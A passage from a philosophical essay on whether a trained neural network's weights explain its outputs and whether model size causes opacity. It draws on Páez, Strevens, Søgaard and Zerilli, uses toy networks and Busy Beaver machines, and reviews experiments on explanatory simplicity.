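None of these philosophers claims that size is harmless. Crook and Kästner quote Chirimuuta's further claim that a trained network's equations, even if written out, would have far more terms than the older models and so be much less intelligible. They accept that the equations might be hard to understand but think the effort could still be worthwhile.

Beisbart's fourth condition gives size a larger role. Suppose a weather network does contain an explanation and a scientist has identified it. Beisbart thinks she would probably still be unable to reason with it, because it would involve too many parameters, whereas good theories have few. She could let the network do the reasoning, but he doubts that this would count as her own understanding, since it would belong to her and the computer together.

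Sullivan grants that hidden details can prevent us from understanding how a model works, but argues that we can often understand the phenomenon it models without them. This does little to help a doctor who asks why the network graded a mammogram as "dense". More evidence about breast tissue may help the doctor decide whether the grade is right, but it can't explain how the network arrived at it.

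## Whether a complete list of a network's weights explains its output

The obvious candidate for an explanation of how the network arrived at a grade is the full calculation, with every weight written out. Erasmus and colleagues count it as a deductive-nomological explanation, which is a deduction from true premises that include a law. Páez replies that the claim "neural networks are explainable" is either trivial or false.

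The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was. Every output would then be explainable, because something produces every output. Erasmus and colleagues also reject this reading. They claim that researchers can write down a text that explains the output. Páez thinks this is false, because such a text must be true and contain laws, and he doubts that a list of weights can meet either requirement.

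### Whether anyone can know the weights

Páez argues that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the parameters or know that a text describing them is true. He supports this by noting that neural networks usually aren't what statisticians call *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of data would rule out all but one setting of their parameters. If we swap the two hidden units of the nine-parameter network, along with their weights and biases, every output stays the same. Ten hidden units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, all of which give the same outputs.

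This is a problem for someone who has to infer the parameters from data, but not for someone who can read them. A shopper can't work out the price of each item from the total, because many sets of prices add up to the same total, but can read the prices on the receipt. Páez grants that a true description of the network exists but calls it "forever inaccessible to human subjects". Yet anyone with the network's file can look up any weight in it, as the shopper can look up a price, and some companies publish the file. His objection does apply to a patient who can only send in a picture and get back a grade, but that patient would lack access to the weights even if there were only nine.

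Páez also says that no deterministic law connects inputs to outputs. One reason he gives is that no class of inputs always leads to a correct decision, but a wrong grade follows from the weights just as a correct one does. Another is that repeating a procedure can give a different result, but he says later that a trained network does not behave randomly. Methods such as LIME can give different results when repeated, but that is a fault in LIME. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, but an engineer can record the random numbers and add them to the premises.

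He is right that the effects of the inputs are entangled. In the nine-parameter network, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0, and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. This makes the network harder to follow, but it doesn't prevent a deduction. In Newton's law of gravitation, too, the extra force from adding a kilogram to one body depends on the mass of the other.

### Whether the weights are laws

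Hempel would not accept as a law any statement that merely joins a finite number of facts about particular things. Suppose all three people in a lift are tall. "Everyone in this lift is tall" implies that Anna, one of the three, is tall. It doesn't explain her height, because it only summarises three facts, including the one we wanted to explain. Páez thinks a description of a trained network is no better, because it is a long conjunction of facts about particular weights and biases. He adds that a network is custom-made for a single purpose, so it has none of the generality of a law.

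This is Páez's strongest objection, and it defeats one way of setting out the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues list "how the weights of all relevant nodes and edges produced the output value" among their law-like premises. If they mean that the weights themselves are laws, Páez is right to reject that.

But Hempel's scheme also has room for particular facts. An astronomer who explains an eclipse uses the law of gravitation together with the masses, positions and velocities of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. Hempel set no limit on the number of such facts, so we can put the weights among them. The laws are then the rules of computation, such as this one for a hidden unit with two inputs:

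For any inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2 and bias b, the output is max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b).

The rule covers every unit of this type in every network, and the deduction fails without it. The output isn't one of the weights, so the explanation doesn't simply repeat what it is meant to explain, as the explanation of the lift does.

It is less clear that the rule is a law of nature. If it defines a mathematical function, no experiment could refute it. If it describes what a certain computer does, it is true only because engineers built and programmed the computer that way. Someone who insists on a law of nature would have to derive the computer's behaviour from the physics of its circuits. Páez doubts that anyone could match events in the circuits to operations in the hidden layers, but chip designers match circuits to operations deliberately, because otherwise the computer would be useless.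 The derivation would be much longer than the list of weights. Requiring a law of nature therefore makes the explanation larger, but doesn't show that no explanation exists.

Some philosophers think an explanation doesn't have to state a law. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon describes Michael Scriven's example of a car radiator that burst because someone left the car outside without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If anyone challenges this explanation, we can cite the law that water expands when it freezes. Scriven held that the law would justify the explanation, which was complete without it. Others regarded laws as "inference tickets", rules that entitle us to move from one fact to another. The rules of computation fit that description well.

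James Woodward's *interventionist* account requires an explanation to include a generalization that correctly predicts how the outcome would change under at least some interventions, which are experimental changes that affect the outcome only through the factor being changed. The generalization doesn't have to be a law of nature, and Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, distinguishes such *invariant* relationships from laws. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* is Hooke's law, which holds that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The relationship fails if the spring breaks, and the stiffness is specific to that spring. It still explains the force of the pull, because we can use it to calculate what the force would be if the spring were stretched more or less. A network's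 function explains its outputs in the same way, because we can use it to calculate what they would be for other inputs, although it contains millions of numbers instead of a single stiffness.

Woodward's account also helps answer the complaint that a network serves only one purpose. On his account, an explanation is deeper if its generalization holds under a wider range of changes to one system, not if it covers more systems. An explanation of how a neural circuit works in one kind of animal doesn't improve when biologists find the same circuit in other animals. Unificationists, who value covering more cases, would disagree. Páez suggests that an account like Woodward's would suit neural networks better than the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues chose, although he thinks it has problems of its own.

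### True premises that make no difference

Even if weights can help explain a network's output, some of them may not belong in the explanation. A premise can be true but irrelevant. In an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg that Kitcher later discussed, someone says that hexed salt dissolved in water because it was hexed. In Salmon's example, a man says that he has not become pregnant because he takes birth control pills. Woodward's account excludes both explanations, since the salt would have dissolved without the hex and the man would not have become pregnant without the pills.

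Erasmus and colleagues agree that an irrelevant premise can make an explanation much worse, but think it remains an explanation. They also say that the complexity of highly accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. They give no argument for this, and it isn't true of every network. Suppose we add a thousand hidden units to the nine-parameter network and set their outgoing weights to 0, so that they don't affect the output. Of the 4,000 new parameters, the 3,000 that determine what these units compute are as irrelevant as the spell. Only the thousand outgoing weights matter, because they keep the units from affecting the output.

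A premise can also be relevant but too specific. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon called Sophie has been trained to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. As *Proportionality* (2021) explains, "the target was scarlet" leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo holds that the target's being red caused the peck, and not its being scarlet. If Sophie had been trained to peck only at scarlet things, "red" would be too vague. A cause is *proportional* to its effect when it is neither too specific nor too vague.

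Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's account leads to explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. More detail lets us answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which seems to favour describing Sophie atom by atom. But "something happened that makes Sophie peck" covers every possible cause of the peck and hardly explains it. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, restates proportionality to avoid such problems, so that it allows a general description like "red" but does not always require one.

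### Removing facts from the nine-parameter network

In *Depth*, Michael Strevens offers a procedure for finding the right level of detail. It starts with a full causal story that implies the event, then removes or weakens each premise as long as the story still implies it. If a rock broke a window, its exact speed affects where the cracks run but not whether the window breaks, so "it was travelling fast enough" will do. The goal is the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain or at least highly probable. To keep the story from becoming empty, Strevens requires all the cases that a premise covers to involve similar physical processes, which rules out "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window."

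We can apply the procedure to the nine-parameter network's output of 1 for the input (0, 1). Since x1 is 0, the two weights that multiply it make no difference. The second hidden unit outputs 0, so the weight of −2 that multiplies its output makes no difference either. We need to know only that the second unit's other weight and its bias add up to no more than zero, which keeps its output at 0. The remaining four parameters are the weight from x2 to the first hidden unit, that unit's bias, the weight from it to the output, and the output unit's bias. We don't need the exact values of even these four, since a weight of 2 into the first hidden unit and a weight of one half out of it would also give 1.

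The same procedure gives different results for other facts we might want to explain. In the table, a parameter matters if and only if changing it alone, even slightly and in either direction, would make the fact false.

| Fact to explain | Parameters we can drop | Need only stay within limits | Matter exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is 0 for (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The output is 1 for (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
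| The output is 0 for (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The output for (0, 1) is 1 higher than for (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

For (0, 0), the four weights from the inputs and the two weights from the hidden units all multiply zeros. For (1, 1), every parameter affects the result. The two outputs are equally simple to state, but explaining the first requires the exact value of only one parameter, while explaining the second requires all nine. The last row compares two outputs, so we can drop the output unit's bias, which adds the same amount to both.

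If we ask a less exact question, we need less exact numbers. Suppose a program reports "yes" whenever the output is above one half. To explain why it reports "yes" for (0, 1), we only need to know that the output is above one half, which would still be true if all the parameters varied somewhat. A mammogram's grade also depends only on which of the four categories ranks first.

An engineer could try this on the breast-density network by changing one weight at a time and running the calculation again. But the results could mislead if two units are each enough to keep the grade at "dense", because the grade would change only when both were removed. The order in which the engineer removes the units then determines which one stays in the explanation. This is one reason researchers can find different circuits that explain the same behaviour.

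### Details that a broader description makes irrelevant

When the nine-parameter network receives (0.2, 0.8), both numbers matter, because changing either one alone changes the output. But once we know that they add up to 1, their exact values make no further difference. "The inputs add up to 1" is like "red" in the pigeon example, and the exact pair is like "scarlet". Woodward calls such details *conditionally irrelevant*. *Autonomy generalised* describes lower-level details as relevant in themselves, but says that higher-level facts make some of them irrelevant. For the same reason, we can often predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without knowing what each molecule is doing.

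The same idea applies to the computer's circuits. Páez cites Juan Durán's point that each run of a program uses different physical parts of the computer, and he sees this as a difficulty for causal explanations of networks. For Woodward, it would be a good reason to leave the circuits out, because once the weights and the input are given, the output is the same whichever transistors compute it.

We can't get rid of most of the weights in the same way. In a ResNet-18 with four categories, the last layer uses 2,052 parameters to calculate the scores from 512 numbers. Once we know those 512 numbers, the other 11 million or so parameters make no further difference to the grade, but the same holds for the last stage of any process once we know the stage before it. If we know that the second-last domino in a row fell, the earlier ones make no further difference to whether the last one falls, yet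 we may still want to know what started the row falling. The 512 numbers need explaining in turn because they describe a later stage of the calculation, whereas the sum of two inputs is a simpler description of the inputs themselves.

### Whether more relevant detail is better

Strevens wants the least detailed explanation that is sufficient, whereas Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) describes an ideal that includes everything relevant. His *ideal explanatory text* for an event would set out every link in the network of causes that led to it, at every level of description, and derive all the laws involved. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinitely long. Nobody could write it down, but scientists aim to be able to produce any part of it that someone needs.

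On this view, a statement explains an event to the extent that it gives correct information about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives a little, and a physics textbook gives far more. No sharp line separates explaining from failing to explain. Even the remark that the ideal text has more than a hundred words has some explanatory value, though Railton puts it at the very bottom of the scale.

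Railton's account therefore doesn't treat length as a defect. The list of weights gives an engineer a great deal of information, because the engineer can use it to work out any step of the calculation. But it is only part of the ideal text, which would also cover the circuits and the training that produced the weights. Railton thinks laws are central to the ideal text but that a statement can explain something without citing one, which weakens Páez's objection about laws.

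Relevant facts don't have to make the event more likely. In one of Railton's examples, a herbicide lowers a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 99.99 per cent to 5 per cent, and the plant survives. The spraying still belongs in the explanation because it determined the plant's chance of surviving. Likewise, the damp day belongs in the explanation of why the magnet with the loose wire moved the bearing, even though it made the movement less likely. Adding the damp day would stop the explanation from meeting Hempel's standard, but not Railton's.

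Elliott Sober has argued that lower-level detail never harms an explanation, and that at worst it "explains too much". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives smoking and lung cancer as a counterexample. Cigarette smoke contains several substances that cause cancer, and each accounts for only some of the cases. Someone who wants to know why lung cancer is common among smokers learns more from "they smoke" than from the name of one of these substances.

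Craver denies the critics' charge that the new mechanists believe more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that a complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. In 2020 he and David Kaplan argued that an explanation is better when it includes more of the *relevant* details. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast that someone wants to explain.

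Such an explanation has no obvious stopping point, because almost any detail makes a difference to something. Most mechanists would explain a gas's behavior by mentioning its molecules but not the exact forces between them, although those forces also have some effect. Choosing a contrast helps us decide what to leave out. If a doctor asks why the network labeled a mammogram "dense" and not "heterogeneous", we can ignore anything that raises both scores equally, just as we ignored the output unit's bias in the last row of the table.

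On these accounts, an explanation is worse if it includes things that make no difference, or more detail than the explanandum calls for, but not just because it is long. An explanation can be long because everything in it matters. Suppose a company made 40,000 payments last year and someone asks why they came to exactly the sum they did. If the accountant leaves out one payment, the total no longer follows. A shorter answer, such as "wages went up", would instead explain why the total was higher than the year before.

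If most of the network's 11 million weights make no difference to a mammogram's grade, even taken together, the full list explains the grade poorly because it includes so much that is irrelevant, as in the hexed salt example. But if nearly all of the weights matter, as in the example of the company's total, and no weaker statement about them would imply the grade, then shortening the explanation by leaving some out would make it worse.

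## Whether size is what makes a model opaque

Someone who has all 11 million weights of the breast-density network still can't say why it graded a mammogram as "dense". One likely reason is the length of the list, but neural networks also differ from simpler models in ways other than size. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among explainable AI researchers that a system is opaque because of its inner complexity and its "sub-symbolic" nature, meaning roughly that it works with numbers that don't individually stand for anything. If complexity alone causes opacity, an equally large decision tree should be just as opaque, and a tiny neural network shouldn't be opaque at all.

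In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) investigated which properties are enough to make neural networks opaque. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has *inference-opacity* if experts can't say, on inspection, why in general an input leads to a certain output. It has *training-opacity* if they can't say, on inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. The two kinds correspond to two reasons a doctor might give for diagnosing cancer. One is that a patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour, and the other is that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

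### Adding one property at a time

We can't find the sources of opacity just by removing a property from a network and checking whether the network becomes transparent, because there may be several sources. If a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy. Søgaard therefore starts with a transparent model, either a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, adds one property in the most natural way, and checks whether the result is opaque. A Naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each category and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent.

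He considers five properties that other writers have blamed:

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a great many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal parameters have no assigned meaning | No | No |
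| Incrementality | Training adjusts it after each small batch of examples | No | Yes, if the order of the batches affects the result |

Søgaard's example for size is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review might contain eight and four. We can explain the second result by saying that the eight positive words outweigh the four negative ones. As reviews get longer, they eventually contain more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. A classifier can sometimes use only a few telling words, but Søgaard points out that many problems have no such solution.

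An expert can still explain a large Naive Bayes classifier's output briefly, as in "the 800 positive words outweigh the 400 negative ones", but this explanation omits which words mattered and how much each one counted. Whether the classifier is opaque therefore depends on how much detail an expert has to give to "say why", which the definition doesn't specify.

The other properties do not make a small model hard to follow. Naive Bayes classifiers already work with continuous probabilities. A decision tree can give 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes, which no linear model can do, since the pattern is the same as in exclusive or. Søgaard also chains together two functions that change at a threshold, as income tax does. The first turns *x* into 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it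 by 4 and adds 3, and otherwise the output is *x*. With a little work, we can see that the chain has three cases:

- Inputs up to 15 stay the same, so 10 gives 10.
- Inputs above 15 and up to 30 become 4*x* + 3, so 20 gives 83.
- Inputs above 30 become 12*x* + 19, so 40 gives 499.

A long enough chain would defeat anyone, but Søgaard counts that as an effect of size.

He compares hidden units, whose parameters nobody has given a meaning, to shorthand such as "mass", which we can use in place of volume times density. The choice of example helps his case, because mass is familiar and has a name. The second hidden unit of the nine-parameter network has no everyday name, but we can still see that it measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1.

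Training-opacity, by contrast, doesn't depend on size. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a billion parameters, anyone can recalculate a single parameter by counting examples, without looking at the others. According to Søgaard, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if it was trained on batches in a random order that nobody recorded. Incremental training doesn't always make a model training-opaque, since the ID5R method builds the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples. Training history doesn't affect inference-opacity. If a network's random initial weights happened to be exactly those that another network reached through training, the two would be equally hard to read.

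Søgaard relies on his own judgement and on which models researchers usually call transparent, not on experiments with people. But he mentions that many researchers regard online random forests, which combine many decision trees, as transparent even though they are large. If those researchers are right, large size alone doesn't make a model opaque. To keep his conclusion, he has to say that they are wrong about large forests, as he does about large Naive Bayes classifiers.

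If Søgaard is right, making a network's values discrete or its functions linear won't make it transparent unless it also becomes much smaller. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. Søgaard agrees with Erasmus and colleagues that large systems can have explanations. In discussing human brains, he writes that "Explanations in terms of billions of neurons are explanations but not useful explanations."

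### Whether nonlinearity makes a large model worse

Søgaard's test shows that nonlinearity doesn't make a small model opaque, but not that a large nonlinear model is as easy to read as a large linear one. Nonlinearity could contribute to opacity only in large models, just as two medicines can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. He replies that some deep networks lack one or more of the five properties, and that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque. This supports the view that size is necessary for opacity, but doesn't establish whether nonlinearity makes a large model more opaque.

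Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks that size does make a model opaque. He calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take it in all at once, and *intelligible* if a person can inspect it part by part. A small linear model is both. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no longer fathomable, but it is still intelligible because each input has a separate effect. A deep network, in his view, is neither and is only *tractable*, meaning that a computer can carry out every step. He likens such systems to what the psychologist David Marr called Type 2 theories, which describe many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

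Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a large linear model or decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network. Zerilli can accept this, since it concerns fathomability, but he maintains that deep networks are opaque in a "categorically different" way.

Søgaard first objects to Zerilli with a counterexample. A simple rule takes the probability from a small Naive Bayes classifier and reports "confident" if it is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, so Zerilli would have to call it unintelligible, although anyone can understand it. Zerilli's own table poses a similar problem for his view, because it lists boosted decision trees and random forests as intelligible, and neither is linear.

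The objection shows that linearity is the wrong place to draw the line, but Zerilli also has a better reason for his distinction, which is that the inputs to a network interact. In a linear model with thirty yes-or-no inputs, we need to learn thirty separate effects. If the inputs can interact, there are 435 pairs and more than a billion possible groups. This suggests that a nonlinear model can become unreadable at a much smaller size than a linear one. But interaction does not show a difference in kind, since the two inputs to the nine-parameter network interact and we can still understand it. Zerilli's own reason for calling the opacity "in principle" is that separating the effects is "practically impossible".

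Søgaard's second objection is that engineers can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree, so if all networks are unintelligible, all trees should be too. But a translation can change a model's size enormously. Consider a layer with one input *x* and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, *x*)

h2 = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

The output is 2·h1 − 4·h2. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its graph has a single peak. Passing the result through a second identical layer gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. A network of twenty such layers has 140 parameters and a graph with 524,288 peaks. An exact decision tree would need more than a million end points, one for each straight piece of the graph.

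Søgaard grants in a footnote that some designs need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand, and that depth adds complexity by creating more interactions. He still thinks that within any one design, opacity comes from size. The zigzag network suggests that parameter count can be a poor measure of opacity even within one design. Adding twenty more layers doubles its parameters, but it stays easy to describe because its graph is still a row of identical peaks, whereas adding twenty layers with irregular weights could make it very hard to describe.

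### The part that labels play

The philosopher Boge argues that AI systems have a new kind of opacity that even highly complex computer simulations lack. As Søgaard reports the view, it can be unclear how a network changes in response to its training data and what it has learned from them, and the second is unique to deep networks. Nobody decides in advance what a network's hidden units will represent, whereas programmers choose the equations in a weather simulation. Søgaard replies that if this opacity is unique to deep networks, it can't be inference-opacity, which other large learning methods also have.

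Not knowing what a parameter represents seems to be a different problem from having too many parameters, but it isn't clear that only neural networks have the first problem. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on an online forum about AI safety, argues that other kinds of model look easier to read mainly because people have labelled their parts. Its example is a diagram of causes in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't depend on these labels, so the same diagram could show how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, how both of these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, we would have to find out what each variable stands for, much as researchers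 do for the units of a neural network.

Labels can also give us false confidence, because they identify a model's inputs without explaining what the weights mean. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for "vaccinated" may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

In the best reply in the post's comments, a commenter compares a neural network that needs *N* unlabelled parameters to solve a problem with a probabilistic model that needs only *M*. The network is obviously harder to interpret if *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, but nobody can read either model if *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion. The commenter therefore suggests the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". This agrees with Søgaard about very large models but allows that one method may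 solve a given problem with a much smaller model than another.

Other commenters thought that two systems of the same size could still differ greatly in how well experts understand them. One said that a probabilistic model comes with a known procedure for drawing conclusions from it. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out this procedure on a huge diagram of causes, they would have learned a great deal about the network, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Another mentioned the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, which are too complex for any one person to understand fully but are far easier to interpret than trained networks, because people designed their parts for known purposes. A third attributed the opacity to learning rather than to networks as such, since an engineer can choose the weights of a small network by hand, as with the nine-parameter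 network, and know what every unit does.

### A machine with ten instructions

Søgaard proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, measuring size by number of parameters. He admits that he can't prove it. A good way to test it is to look for something with a very short description that experts still can't explain on inspection.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. What it does next depends only on the symbol in front of it and on which of a few internal states it is in. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989:

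| State | If the symbol is 0 | If the symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, go right, stop | write 0, go left, enter A |

The machine stops after 47,176,870 steps if it starts in state A on a tape of 0s. Someone following it at one step a second would need about 546 days. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that no other machine with five states and two symbols runs longer before stopping. Their proof, which a computer checked, determines for each of 181,385,789 machines whether it ever stops.

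By Søgaard's own argument, training history makes no difference to inference-opacity, which he defines only by whether experts can say why an input leads to an output. So he could not reject this machine as a model just because nobody trained it to predict anything.

For the blank tape, they can. Michel (2013), in *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition*, reports that the whole run comes down to three rules, which the machine applies fifteen times. At certain moments the machine is in state A, with an unbroken row of *n* 1s just to its right and 0s everywhere else. What happens next depends on the remainder when we divide *n* by 3:

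- If *n* = 3*k*, the machine eventually produces a row of 5*k* + 6.
- If *n* = 3*k* + 1, it produces a row of 5*k* + 9.
- If *n* = 3*k* + 2, it stops.

Starting from *n* = 0, the rows have lengths 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. Dividing the last number by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine stops. Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but the rules are hard to see from the ten instructions. Michel published his analysis in 1993, four years after the machine's discovery.

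Søgaard's definition also covers why the machine behaves as it does *in general*. If the machine starts with a row of some other length, we can apply the rules and see whether it stops. But according to Michel, determining which inputs make it stop is an open problem in number theory. If we apply this general part of the definition, the machine is inference-opaque, even though its full description fits in a small table.

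Another five-state machine, Skelet #17, is a counterexample even for a single input. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev's program failed to determine whether the machine stops on a blank tape. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never does, and the computer-checkable version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Blanchard and colleagues needed individual proofs for thirteen machines, including this one. For some six-state machines, it is still unknown whether they stop.

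The hypothesis is therefore false if size means the length of the description. Søgaard could defend it by also counting the steps of the run. He comes close to this when he writes that a network performs too many computations for us to grasp its workings directly. But a long run doesn't by itself make something opaque. A machine that did nothing but write a 1 and move right 47 million times would be easy to understand. Marxen and Buntrock's machine was hard to understand until someone found a shorter account of its run, and for Skelet #17 even the proof that it never stops is long.

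The difference between the size of a network's description and the length of its run matters little for the breast-density network, which has millions of parameters and performs billions of operations. It matters more for a chatbot, which reuses its parameters for every token, so a longer answer takes a longer run of the same network.

Size also affects Søgaard's result about training. Suppose we train a unit with two parameters on three examples, in an order we have written down. The final values may depend on the order, but we can follow all three adjustments by hand, so order-sensitive training isn't enough to make a model training-opaque. With ten million examples, the training run would be too long for us to follow, even with a complete record.

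## What size of explanation people can use and which they prefer

Søgaard decided which models are opaque by examining them himself. Psychologists and computer scientists have instead given people explanations of different sizes and recorded their responses. In some experiments, they asked people which explanation they preferred. In others, they tested whether people could work through an explanation, for instance by using it to predict what a model would do, or whether it helped them make better decisions. The results can differ, because people may like an explanation they can't use, or use one correctly and still decide badly.

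These experiments measure how readers respond to explanations, so they are evidence about intelligibility. They are evidence about how good an explanation is only if its quality depends on its readers, as pragmatists believe. Strevens thinks a good explanation contains just the facts that make a difference to the outcome, so he could accept every result below without changing his mind.

### One disease or two

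In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to explain the symptoms of an imaginary alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases always cause one symptom each. In the first experiment, which had 48 participants, 96 per cent of those given this choice preferred the single disease to the pair.

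They may have been judging probability, because catching one rare disease is more likely than catching two. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If aliens catch the diseases independently, about 100 have both of the other two, so the pair is twice as likely as the single disease. Across all the versions, the students chose as if, before seeing the numbers, they had thought the single disease about four times as likely as the pair. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third chose the single disease.

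Most of the students could do the arithmetic, since 69 per cent solved a problem that required the same kind of calculation. About half justified their choice by saying it was more probable, including some who had chosen the less probable explanation. Those students seem to have taken simplicity as a sign of truth. Lombrozo also found that people who settled on a simple but unlikely explanation could later overestimate how common its cause was. But people gave up their preference for the simpler explanation when the information clearly showed that two diseases were more probable.

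*Inside Ockham's Razor* discusses a possible reason people prefer short explanations. "Treda has this disease" can mean that Treda has it and perhaps others too, or that Treda has it and no others. According to Neuroscience News, the hypothesis is that people tend to judge explanations in the first sense even when the second is more appropriate. A short explanation can then seem more probable because it leaves open whether Treda has other diseases. In the version of Lombrozo's experiment where the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, 610 aliens had one disease of the pair and 620 had the other. Fewer than two aliens would then have had only the single disease that causes both symptoms, while about 470 would have had only the pair, making the pair almost 300 times as likely in the second sense.

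The students in Lombrozo's study had to work out which explanation was true. They had good reason to be wary of extra causes, because each one might not have happened. That reason doesn't apply to a long list of weights, because anyone with the network's file can check them.

### When people want more causes

People often prefer explanations of real events that give more causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes a 2017 study in which Zemla and colleagues asked questions such as why China's population wasn't shrinking after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and people in the countryside were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that gave all these reasons. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the combined answers higher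 on average than the separate ones.

Both answers about China could be true, and together they may explain more of the population's size than either does alone. But in Lombrozo's experiment, one disease was enough to produce both symptoms, so adding others explained nothing more.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, explain the difference with Bayes' theorem, which can compare two explanations, A and B, of the same evidence:

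odds of A over B, given the evidence = (prior probability of A ÷ prior probability of B) × (probability of the evidence if A ÷ probability of the evidence if B)

Simple explanations tend to have higher prior probabilities, but complex ones often fit the evidence better. Suppose a plane crashes because either the landing system failed or both the wings and the engine did. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they are independent, the single failure starts out 1,000 times as likely as the double one. Then suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If the double failure was certain to cause both the smoke and the crash, and the landing system failure had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing both, the double failure becomes ten times as likely as the single one.

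Johnson and colleagues argue that people who lack exact figures use an explanation's simplicity to guess its prior probability and its complexity to guess how well it fits the evidence. To test this, they recruited 80 people and excluded nine for failing memory checks. Participants read about elves and other imaginary creatures. One infection could cause two symptoms, and two other diseases could each cause one of them. One group rated which elf they would be more likely to pick at random, and leaned towards the one with a single disease by 2.19 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Another group rated which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, and leaned towards the one with two diseases by 1.41 points, although nothing in the story supported that answer.

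The balance also depends on the subject. In the largest of their studies, with 479 participants before exclusions, people preferred a single cause more strongly in physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, than in social ones, such as volleyball teams. The preference was also stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes. But even for social systems with unreliable causes, people on average preferred one cause to two. Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* and also found that the preference varies with how causes and effects are connected.

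### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer think people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, which they call *complexity matching*. They tested this with short stories about a university, a company, a baseball team and an employee. In three of their four studies, the complex version of a story gave three details, such as that the university had risen in the rankings, its graduates were finding jobs and its new students had excellent grades. The simple version gave only one of the three.

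| Participants | Task | Complex event | Simple event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | Say how complex a satisfying explanation would be, from 1 to 9 | 5.59 | 4.95 |
| 201 | Write an explanation | 30.9 words | 26.4 words |
| 523 | Rate satisfaction with another person's explanation, from 1 to 9 | Rises 0.52 for each extra point of complexity | Rises 0.24 for each extra point of complexity |
| 253 | Same as for the 286, but with stories that had equally many details | 5.67 | 5.15 |

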